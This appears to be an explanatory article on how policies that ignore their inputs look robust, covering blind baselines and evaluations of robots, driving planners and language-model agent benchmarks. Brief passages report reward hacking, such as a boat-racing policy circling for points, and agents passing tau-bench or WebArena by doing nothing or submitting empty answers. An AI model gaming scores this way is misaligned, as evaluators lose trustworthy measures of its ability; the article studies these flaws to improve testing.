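# Policies that look robust because they ignore their inputs

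## What it means for a policy to ignore its inputs

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. An observation is whatever information reaches the policy, such as a camera image, a joint angle or a written instruction. It can misrepresent the world, as when a smudged lens changes the image but not the scene. An engineer can write the policy by hand, or a computer can learn it from examples or by trial and error. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error branch of the field, but it also covers a language model, whose observation is the prompt and whose action is the answer. A reward is a number that scores the results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training looks for a policy that collects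 as much reward as possible over time.

A policy ignores an input if changing that input does not change the policy's output. Adding noise to the input therefore cannot hurt the policy's performance. A policy that uses the input but is skilled enough to cope with the noise would also show no drop in performance, so a tester cannot distinguish the two by this result alone.

Testers usually run such checks because they worry about distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in testing or use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. A policy is robust if such differences don't degrade its performance, though definitions vary. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's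 guidance on AI risk, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance" when circumstances vary. This definition doesn't require the level to be high. NIST treats accuracy as a separate property and warns that the two can be in tension.

Research on language models often uses a narrower definition. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, count a model as robust on a question if it gives the same answer across rewordings and other changes that keep the meaning. By that measure, a model that answered "yes" to everything would be perfectly robust. The models they tested did not behave this way. Across nine models and six datasets, with 24 variants of each question, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, so the consistent models were mostly the ones that were good at the task.

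### The parcel sorter

Suppose a robot in a depot sends each parcel down a left or a right chute. A camera photographs the parcel's label, which shows where it belongs, and 80% of parcels belong on the left. The robot earns one point for each parcel in the correct chute. One candidate policy reads the label. Its accuracy depends on the camera, and it makes errors at the same rate for both chutes. The other policy sends every parcel left, regardless of the label.

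| Condition | Label-reading policy | "Always left" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean camera, 80% belong left | 95% | 80% |
| Mild blur, 80% belong left | 85% | 80% |
| Heavy blur, 80% belong left | 70% | 80% |
| Clean camera, 50% belong left | 95% | 50% |

In the first three rows, "always left" looks like the robust policy. Blur doesn't change its accuracy but lowers the reader's by 25 points, so any score based only on the size of the drop will rank "always left" first. It is also more accurate than the reader under heavy blur. In the last row, where the stream becomes half left and half right, "always left" falls to 50%, while the reader stays at 95% because its error rate is the same for both chutes.

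The overall percentages also don't show which parcels are misdirected. Out of 100 parcels in the original stream, "always left" misdirects all 20 that belong on the right. With a clean camera, the reader misdirects five on average, four that belong on the left and one that belongs on the right.

### Constant, open-loop and partial

"Always left" is a constant policy. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy π as a function that assigns each state x a probability distribution over actions, and calls it constant if π(x) = π(y) for every pair of states x and y. A constant policy can therefore choose actions at random. A robot that ignores the label and picks left with probability 0.8 is constant, and with or without blur it sorts 68% of the original stream correctly (0.8 × 0.8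 for the left-bound parcels plus 0.2 × 0.2 for the rest).

An open-loop policy follows a schedule fixed in advance, so its actions vary with time but not with observations. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an open-loop controller as one that receives no observations from its environment, so the designer can optimise only a sequence of actions. In the depot, "four lefts, then a right, then repeat" is an open-loop policy. If parcels arrive in random order, it also scores 68%. Someone watching the robot would see it use both chutes in about the correct proportions and might well conclude that it was reading labels.

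Other policies ignore a single input and use the rest. If the robot had a scale, it could adjust its grip to each parcel's weight but still ignore the label and push everything left. This case is harder to spot, because the robot visibly reacts to its surroundings. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that some robot models come to ignore their written instructions in this way. However, Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found others whose success rate changes by tens of points when one word of the instruction changes.

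All of these definitions concern behaviour, so a policy that runs every camera image through a large neural network still ignores the image if it always outputs "left". A policy can also ignore its inputs partially. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) states that the less a policy's actions vary with the state, the less a disturbance to its observations affects those actions. A constant policy is the limiting case, where the disturbance has no effect.

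### Shifts that change the correct action

Blur leaves the correct action unchanged. A parcel that belonged on the left still belongs there after someone smears the lens. Turning the original stream into a half-and-half stream would mean relabeling 30 of the 80 left-bound parcels in every 100, which changes the correct action for those 30. "Always left" now gets all 30 wrong, which accounts for its entire drop from 80% to 50%.

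Statisticians classify shifts slightly differently. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes three types. Covariate shift changes the inputs but keeps the relation between an input and its correct answer. Blur is roughly of this type. Prior probability shift changes how common each answer is but keeps the appearance of each class, which is exactly what happens in the half-and-half stream. Concept shift keeps the inputs but changes their correct answers. This would happen at the depot if a manager swapped the two chutes overnight and left the labels alone. The reader would drop from 95% to 5%, and "always left" from 80% to 20%. Neither policy observes anything that would reveal the swap, so this kind of test reveals little about whether a policy uses its inputs. A test of that has to change the correct action and make the change detectable from the input.

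Experiments on simulated walking robots show this contrast. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) compares policies from standard reinforcement learning algorithms with an open-loop policy in which each joint follows a simple wave. The open-loop policy's target positions can all be computed in advance, although a low-level motor controller still converts them into forces. Sensor noise or failure degraded the learned policies but did not affect the open-loop one. Random pushes of five newtons, about 50 per trial, did worsen its performance. A push changes which movement would keep the robot going, unlike a sensor fault, and a fixed schedule cannot adjust.

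### Invariance tests and change tests

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the correct action unchanged and checks that the policy's action stays the same. A change test changes the input in a way that should change the correct action and checks that the policy's action changes to match.

Both tests are easy to run on the parcel sorter. An invariance test takes two photographs of each parcel, one with a clean camera and one with heavy blur, and counts how often the robot picks the same chute. "Always left" passes every time. The reader passes 68% of the time if its errors on the two photographs are independent (0.95 × 0.70 for both correct, plus 0.05 × 0.30 for both wrong). A change test photographs a parcel with a left label, then with a right label in its place, and requires the correct chute both times. The reader passes about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95).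 "Always left" never passes, because it is correct on only one photograph of each pair.

No amount of invariance testing would have exposed the deterministic constant policy, because each test checks whether two outputs match, and its outputs always match. Adding more kinds of blur, glare or scratches would only have added tests that it passes. Invariance tests are still worth running on a policy known to depend on its input. The reader's 68%, for example, reflects a real weakness that the depot would want to fix.

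A well-known invariance test in language processing comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which swapped one place name for another in tweets addressed to airlines and required the predicted sentiment to stay the same. Google's commercial model at the time failed on 20.8% of these swaps, while a model that called every tweet neutral would have failed on none. The paper also introduced a directional expectation test, which comes close to a change test. One version added "You are lame." to the end of a tweet and required that the sentiment not become more positive. The all-neutral model passes this too, because the test does not require the sentiment to become more negative. A change test therefore has to use pairs of inputs with different correct answers and score the model on both.

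*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) builds test items this way, with experts making small edits that change the correct answer. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a model without changing the correct answer, and the paper calls them "almost the methodological opposite".

A mathematical proof that a classifier is robust can also be a proof that it ignores meaningful changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits. It was proven that, for 87% of test images, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not shift the classifier from the correct answer. They then looked for changes within that limit that made people see a different digit. On the altered images, the classifier agreed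 with human judges 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% of the time when people had made them by hand, which is about what guessing among ten digits would give. The proof was valid, but it covered changes that should have altered the answer as well as changes that should not. This failure is called excessive invariance, a term from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). Tramèr and colleagues also found that making a classifier more robust to meaningless changes left it more prone to miss meaningful ones.

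### Shortcuts and reward hacking

Two established ideas overlap with input-ignoring, and it is easy to run all three together.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave the term "shortcut learning" its current sense. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data, and on test data of the same kind, but differs from the rule the designers intended and fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the image, because each shape had always appeared in its own two corners. Its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

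Reward hacking means earning a high reward or test score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Dharna and colleagues describe two overlapping forms, in which a system satisfies the letter of the task without solving it or breaks constraints that the designers took for granted. In their first example of gaming the score, a policy trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average but never finished the race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward.

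Whether an input-ignoring policy is a shortcut depends on how well it does before conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues consider a rule that answers "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. Every image contains one, so the rule always gives the same answer, and they class it as a non-solution because it does badly even on the training data. "Always left", which is right 80% of the time, is near the border between a non-solution and a shortcut. If 99% of parcels belonged on the left, most people would call it a shortcut. A more typical shortcut would be a robot that sorted by box colour because one left-bound customer happened to use brown boxes. It would ignore the label and rely on a colour that has so far correlated with it.

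Reward hacking depends on what is rewarded. Suppose the depot rewarded the robot for choosing the same chute with and without blur. "Always left" would then receive the maximum reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as a hack when optimising the stand-in reward leaves it with less true reward than a base policy, the one in use before. If the true reward is accuracy, "always left", at 80%, is a hack if it replaced the label reader with a clean camera, which was 95% accurate, but not if it replaced a coin flip, which was 50% accurate. A policy can also hack its reward while depending closely on its inputs, as the racing boat did by timing its turns to the reappearance of the targets.

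Ignoring an input is sometimes correct. When Raffin and colleagues trained one of their learned policies with noise on one sensor, it learned to disregard that sensor. The sensor was not essential to walking well, and the policy trained without noise was needlessly fragile because it still reacted to it. Ignoring the label can also be correct in the depot. Under heavy blur, out of 100 parcels in the original stream, the reader will read "right" on 38, of which 14 belong there and 24 are misread left-bound parcels. To get the most parcels into the correct chute, the robot should send all 38 left. Under mild blur, the reader reads "right" on 29, of which 17 are correct, so the robot should follow the label again.

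## Measuring how much a task needs its observations

With a clean camera the parcel robot should read the label, and under heavy blur it should ignore it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a blur-proof robot is competent or merely insensitive has to find out which of these cases the test resembles. This takes two policies, the best one that receives the input and the best one that doesn't. The value of observation is the gap between their scores:

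value of observation = best score with the input − best score without it

The blind baseline is the score without the input. "Blind" applies to any missing input, including a written instruction. The true value of observation is never negative, because a policy that receives an input can ignore it.

### What the parcel label is worth

Without the label, the robot's best policy is "always left", which scores 80% on the original stream. If parcels arrive in random order, no schedule or random mixture of actions does better. A policy that reads the label scores 95% with a clean camera, so the label adds 15 percentage points in that case.

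| Condition | Best score with the label | Best score without it | Value of observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean camera, 80% belong left | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Mild blur, 80% belong left | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Heavy blur, 80% belong left | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Clean camera, 50% belong left | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Heavy blur, 50% belong left | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The third row is 0 rather than −10 because the best policy that receives the blurred image ignores it and sends every parcel left. The −10 would come from using the label reader, which scores only 70% in that condition.

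This is because most of the parcels that the robot reads as "right" under heavy blur are misread left-bound ones. With 80% of parcels left-bound and a 30% reading error, Bayes' rule, which turns the reliability of evidence into the probability of what it points to, gives the probability that such a parcel belongs on the left:

(0.8 × 0.30) / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

A "left" reading makes left even more likely, at about 90%. Left is the better choice whichever reading the robot gets, so the reading can't improve its decision.

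The same reasoning gives the threshold error rate above which the label stops being useful. Let e be the share of labels that the robot misreads. The robot should send a parcel left despite a "right" reading when misread left-bound parcels outnumber correctly read right-bound ones, which means 0.8e > 0.2(1 − e), or e > 0.2. The label becomes useful again when e exceeds 0.8, if the robot knows to do the opposite of what it reads. If 99% of parcels belonged on the left, the threshold would be 1%, and even the clean camera would be too unreliable to help.

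The value of observation also depends on the scoring. Suppose the depot gave two points for each right-bound parcel in the correct chute and one for each left-bound parcel. Under heavy blur, "always left" would still earn 80 points per 100 parcels, but following the label would earn 84 (56 + 2 × 14), so the blurred label would now be worth four points. A value of observation therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the mix of cases, the quality of the input and the scoring rule.

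### Building a fair blind baseline

Outside toy examples, the best possible scores are usually unknown, so the evaluator has to use the scores of the best policies found so far. The input will look more valuable than it is if the blind policy is poorly trained, and less valuable if the policy that sees the input is poorly trained.

Researchers tend to put less effort into the blind policy. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) trained models on language alone or vision alone for several visual navigation and question answering benchmarks. These models beat the benchmarks' own baselines in every case, and some beat models that received both inputs. A blind baseline needs the same reward and as much tuning as the policy it is compared with.

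The search can start with constant policies, including doing nothing, which earns points on some benchmarks for language-model agents. It should then cover open-loop policies, because some tasks can be solved by knowing only the time step. If the depot's parcels always arrived in the order four left, one right, an open-loop policy would sort all of them correctly without reading the label. An evaluator who tried only constant policies would find a blind baseline of 80% and wrongly conclude that the label was worth 15 points.

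The test should remove inputs one at a time and also together. If each parcel carried both a printed address and a barcode, removing either would not lower the robot's performance, and only removing both would show that it needs one of them. If the label instead gave only a customer number, and a screen listed the chute for each customer that day, neither input would help without the other, so removing either would lower performance as much as removing both.

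The blind policy should be trained, as well as tested, without the input. Blanking the input of a policy that was trained with it shows how much that policy relies on the input, but a policy trained without it might still perform the task well.

### Atari games played from memory

For several years, reinforcement learning researchers used a set of tests in which the value of observation was zero. The Arcade Learning Environment lets a program play dozens of Atari 2600 games from the screen image. As Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, the original console had no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same joystick moves always produced the same result. Anyone could record the moves of a successful game, replay them without looking at the screen, and get the same score.

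An algorithm called the Brute exploited this. It kept a tree of the sequences it had tried, repeated the best one and occasionally made a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation that Machado and colleagues cite, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was sticky actions. At each time step, the game ignores the player's new action with probability ς and repeats the previous one:

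action executed = the new action with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action with probability ς

With ς = 0.25, a new move takes effect immediately three times out of four. A memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game, while a player who watches the screen can adjust. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to play from the screen, after 50 million frames of training.

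| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's barely changed. The Brute did store screen images along with its moves, but without randomness the moves already determined the images, so the images added no information.

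A weak blind baseline can overstate how much a task needs its observations. In Freeway, the Brute scored 1.1 and DQN scored 32.2, but the gap came from the Brute's poor search. Replaying the actions from one of DQN's own games would have scored about 32 without using the screen.

Other researchers had tried to prevent memorisation by starting each game with a random number of idle moves or from a random point in a human's game. These methods changed only the starting state, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still performed well. Replacing some of the player's moves with random ones prevents memorisation, but it can ruin good play. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. Sticky actions do less damage because a player can stop moving before reaching the edge.

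### Walking on a schedule

The simulated walking robots from Raffin and colleagues are a harder case, since it isn't obvious in advance whether a two-legged machine can stay upright without sensing its own body. Their open-loop policy sets a target angle for each joint i at time t:

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ the joint's offset from the other joints in the cycle. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, which lets a leg swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds. A search algorithm tunes the parameters, about a dozen in total, using only each trial's total score. Policies trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had on average 27,000 times as many parameters.

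The researchers used five standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and four learning algorithms. The table compares the best of the four algorithms with the open-loop policy.

| Task | Best learned policy | Open-loop | Open-loop, three times the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,267 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 334 | 356 | 357 |
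| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

In Swimmer, two sine waves at 0.62 cycles per second, slightly out of step, beat every learned policy. Observations can't have made the task harder, so the learning algorithms must have missed a policy at least as good as the sine waves. A negative gap like this always means that the search for a policy with access to observations fell short.

In the other four tasks, observations do seem to help, but estimates of how much depend heavily on the open-loop search. Tripling the search budget raised the open-loop score on Walker2d from 47% to 78% of the best learned score. The learned policies did not get the same increase and might have improved too.

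The open-loop results also include some hidden feedback, because the low-level motor controller compares the target angles with the actual joint angles and speeds. Raffin and colleagues treat the controller as part of the environment, which is reasonable because many real robots come with one. But this means the scores measure what a robot can do when its policy gets no observations but its motor controller still senses the joints.

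The sensor faults that hurt only the learned policies affected one number in the observations, the position of the robot's end-effector. The researchers either added noise of varying strength or froze the reading at zero or five. SAC's performance fell quickly, while two of the other algorithms held up better but still got worse.

The researchers then moved both kinds of policy from simulation to a real four-legged robot, about the size of a cat, with springs in its joints. SAC reached 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot. The open-loop policy reached 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 on the real robot, which was the fastest walk recorded for that machine.

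This advantage is real, but it probably doesn't measure how useful the sensors were. SAC had learned to send rapid, jerky commands that the motors couldn't follow well, while sine waves are smooth by design. The researchers had also deliberately left out the usual precautions, such as varying the simulated conditions during training. A learned policy with smoother commands might have kept its speed while still using its sensors.

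### Driving without cameras

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. Many researchers have tested planners on nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded drives, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The test compares the planned path with the one the human driver took. Driving researchers call this open-loop evaluation because the plan never affects what happens next. "Open-loop" describes the test, not the planner, which may use cameras.

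In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called AD-MLP that received no camera images. When its only input was the car's recent path, its plans were on average 0.97 metres from the human driver's. Adding acceleration cut the error to 0.49 metres, then adding speed cut it to 0.35, and then adding a command to turn left, turn right or go straight cut it to 0.29. VAD, a leading planner that uses cameras, had an error of 0.37 metres. AD-MLP's plans collided with other objects slightly more often than VAD's, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

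Some of these inputs revealed part of the answer. Following common practice, the researchers derived the command from the recording, setting it to "left" or "right" if the car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. The recent path also came from the human driver whom the planner was supposed to match. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the path and still got an error of 0.35 metres. They found that 73.9% of the data was straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually close to correct.

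They also altered the inputs of VAD, which used both cameras and the car's motion. Simulated snow, fog, glare and rain raised its error only from 0.37 metres to about 0.45, because VAD made little use of its cameras. Replacing every image with a blank one raised the error to just 0.46, whereas halving the speed reading raised it to 3.19. A tester who simulated only bad weather could easily have reported that VAD's vision was robust to it.

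Li and colleagues exposed some of the weakness with a different score, which counts how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. Their camera-free network did so 2.93% of the time, compared with 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD, which both use cameras. However, a planner can also do well on this measure by barely moving. When they set VAD's speed reading to zero, it planned to stay almost still and crossed the edge only 1.23% of the time, the lowest rate of the four.

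Later benchmarks were designed to make cameras necessary. *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates the planned path for four seconds while other traffic repeats its recorded movements, and scores safety, progress and comfort instead of distance from the human's path. It also excludes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed. This seemed to work at first, since a small camera-free network scored 66.4 out of 100 and the best planners with cameras now score about 94.

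Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, built stronger blind baselines from a planner called DrivoR.

| Planner | What it receives | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | The car's current motion | 20.7 |
| Small network | The car's motion and a turn command | 66.4 |
| DrivoR without cameras | The car's motion and a turn command | 72.9 |
| MemoryDrivoR | The same, plus its location and memories of earlier drives there | 91.1 |
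| DrivoR | The car's motion, a turn command and cameras | 93.7 |

MemoryDrivoR looks up stored camera data from previous drives within 20 metres of the car. This data can show the layout of the road and how busy it tends to be, but not where other cars are now or whether the light is red. So the 2.6-point gap between the last two rows estimates the value of seeing the current scene when the planner already has data from past drives there. An evaluator who had stopped at the small network would have put the value of cameras at about 27 points.

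The memory planner did well partly by driving slowly, which kept it clear of other traffic for four seconds. It also benefited from its starting speed and acceleration. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner could keep braking without seeing the light.

Bench2Drive removes both advantages. It runs a full simulation in which the planner's actions change what happens next, the routes are longer and the car starts from rest. Löwens and colleagues found that DrivoR completed 30.5% of these routes without an infraction when given cameras, 9.5% when given memories and 2.4% when given neither. AD-MLP completed none. Even so, the memory planner succeeded on all five routes in which another vehicle cut in on a highway, because always slowing down before the merge was enough. *DriveE2E* (2025), which also uses more varied driving, found that AD-MLP had the largest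 distance error and a success rate of 1%. This suggests that comparing a planner's path with a human's can identify a blind planner if the roads are difficult enough.

Longer drives don't always produce a large gap between the memory planner and the camera planner. On the HUGSIM benchmark, where episodes last up to 56 seconds but routes are mostly straight, the memory planner scored 32.2 and the camera planner 36.4. Other vehicles matter more than drive length. When the RealEngine simulator inserted extra traffic into NAVSIM scenes, the memory planner scored 28.1, the camera planner 53.8, and holding a constant velocity 36.3.

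NAVSIM's score is still somewhat useful for comparing planners that have cameras. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight of them and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores. Distance from the human's path had no significant correlation with driving in the full simulation. But the correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive needn't hold for other kinds of planner. SafeDrive, one of the eight, scored 91.6 on NAVSIM and 66.8 on Bench2Drive's main driving score. The memory planner had nearly the same NAVSIM score but scored 34.7 on Bench2Drive.

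*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's separate comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the two had a correlation of 0.97, which a corrected version of the score reduced to 0.06.

### When ignoring an input is right

If the value of observation is zero under the conditions a policy will face, the policy can ignore its input without performing worse, and doing so prevents errors in that input from affecting it. This is why SAC could safely learn to disregard the noisy end-effector reading.

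Designers can make the same choice before training. The cat-sized robot had no camera, and its learned policy received only joint positions and velocities. Leaving out the camera makes sense on an even floor, where an image of the room would rarely change where the next foot should go, and a policy trained with images might stumble when the lighting changed. On a staircase, an image would show where the next step is, so designers would need to reconsider leaving out the camera.

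An input that is usually valuable can also become useless for a while. In *Lights out*, Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023) give the example of a light failing in a hallway, which completely changes what a robot observes but not the way to the door. The robot should carry on from the last thing it saw. They trained agents to cross a small maze in which some squares hid the agent's position. Agents that learned to predict fewer than four steps ahead never reached the goal in time. One that learned to predict seven steps ahead finished in close to the minimum of 34 steps, using its observations where it had them and acting from memory elsewhere. They ran only three trials per setting, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

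Ignoring an input can also help when an opponent controls what it contains. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied games between simulated humanoid robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers then trained a new blocker, the adversary, to beat this runner. The adversary stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

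They next masked the runner by fixing its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The runner could still sense its own body.

| Opponent | Opponent's wins against the normal runner | Opponent's wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking made the runner almost immune to the adversary but much worse at getting past an opponent that tried to block it. On these figures, the masked runner wins more games overall than the unmasked one only if adversaries make up more than about 27% of the opponents.

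Gleave and colleagues point out that observations never have negative value for an ideal reasoner, citing a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good. The runner was not an ideal reasoner, so seeing its opponent's position could hurt it. It had learned to respond to that position in ways that worked against normal blockers, and it kept responding in those ways when the position was misleading. A better runner would have used the position against the normal blocker and ignored it against the adversary. The 31-point loss against the normal blocker is also an imperfect estimate of what the observation was worth, because the masked runner was never trained without it.

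Further training moved the runner somewhat closer to this ideal. After practice against both opponents, it lost to the adversary only about 10% of the time, though its losses to the normal blocker rose to 57%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the original had. It lay down where the runner would trip over it, and a runner that ignored its opponent's position would be unable to step around it.

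## Scores earned by empty and constant answers on language-model benchmarks

A first blind baseline for a language model requires no training, whereas a good one for a robot or a self-driving planner requires training a policy without the missing input. The evaluator submits an empty answer to every task, then one fixed text, then a refusal, and records the scores. None of these policies reads the prompt, so any points they earn are available to a model that doesn't read it.

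Empty and constant answers should score close to zero, and on some benchmarks they do. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran prepared answers through the checker of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can write a correct call to a piece of software. Calls with empty arguments failed on all 400 items. Several other benchmarks give such answers much higher scores.

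### Doing nothing at the airline help desk

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the expected one. On some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for a required piece of text.

In some tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged database. If a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and decline. The task may not require the agent to say anything specific. An agent that ends the conversation immediately also leaves the database unchanged.

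Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that did this. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. They report that an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 35% on the airline tasks. They also tried an agent that changed nothing and printed all the data it could reach, which scored 40% and 9.6%. The extra points came from tasks where the program looks for a string such as "4", which that output is bound to contain.

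The grading works well when a task requires a change. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues altered one database entry in a recorded run that had passed, the score fell from 1 to 0. A wrong answer where the task required a particular text had the same effect. They also found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The 6.0% from Zhu and colleagues would be about seven tasks, and it isn't clear why the counts differ. On either count, the problem is small in retail and large in the airline tasks, where the agent should turn down far more of the requests.

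### Why repeated trials did not lower the score

The designers of τ-bench cared about reliability, so they reported a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If pᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i, then

pass^k = the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task scores 70% on pass^1 and 24% on pass^4. But the do-nothing agent does the same thing on every attempt, so its success rate on each task is either 0 or 1. Raising either number to the power k doesn't change it, so the agent scores 38% for any k. The figures for the other two agents come from the 2024 leaderboard published with *τ-bench*.

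| Agent, airline tasks | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Do nothing | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

Doing nothing ranks last when policies are scored on a single attempt, but first when they are scored on two or more. Repeating a trial is a form of invariance test, which a constant policy always passes. Its lead grew as the reliability requirement became stricter.

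Some later models also failed to beat this baseline. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 evaluations on the 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort scored 30% and o3 scored 20%.

GPT-5 passed 15 customer-service tasks and the do-nothing agent passes 19, so (assuming the same version of the tasks) GPT-5 must have failed at least four that an agent can pass by doing nothing. This doesn't show that GPT-5 was worse than nothing at customer service, because all 15 of its passes could be tasks that require a change to the database, none of which the do-nothing agent can pass. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27, of which at least eight required more than doing nothing, but the totals don't show the exact number for either model.

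Errors in the benchmark also caused some failures. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and released a corrected version. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that required cancelling a flight against the policy, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed.

### Whether the repairs removed the free points

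Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has since revised many of the tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks in the March 2026 release, τ³-bench. In the ambiguous tasks that the paper examined, the edits changed the customer's instructions or the reference actions.

These edits mostly fix wrong or ambiguous answer keys, not the problem of rewarding inaction. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March release still grades airline tasks by the final database and the required text, so an agent that does nothing still passes any task that needs no database change and no particular text. For 112 retail tasks, the release adds a language-model judge that checks statements about what the agent did or said, but only 40 of those tasks have any such statements.

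Deleting the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing would remove requests that the agent should refuse. An agent that granted every request would then lose no points for ignoring the policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, partly because it has many requests that should be refused. An agent has to read the booking and the policy to know that refusal is correct, but the grader can't distinguish an agent that refused for this reason from one that read neither.

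### Credit for blank work

Empty submissions have also earned points on tasks where they are wrong. WebArena tests agents on copies of real websites. Some of its questions have no answer, and the expected reply to those is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading these replies also accepted an empty one, which let an agent that does nothing pass 4.4% of the benchmark.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a WildClawBench run in which an agent was asked to summarise a book chapter but opened the file and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission as invalid, but the scoring program still gave it a perfect score. When the researchers rescored the run with the validity check enforced, the score fell from 1 to 0. They found no sign that the agent was trying to exploit anything.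 They had selected this run as part of a suspicious-looking set, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found a more systematic fault in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. In it, an agent downloads pages of trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the result. The researchers gave the original scoring program three submissions with equally tidy documentation.

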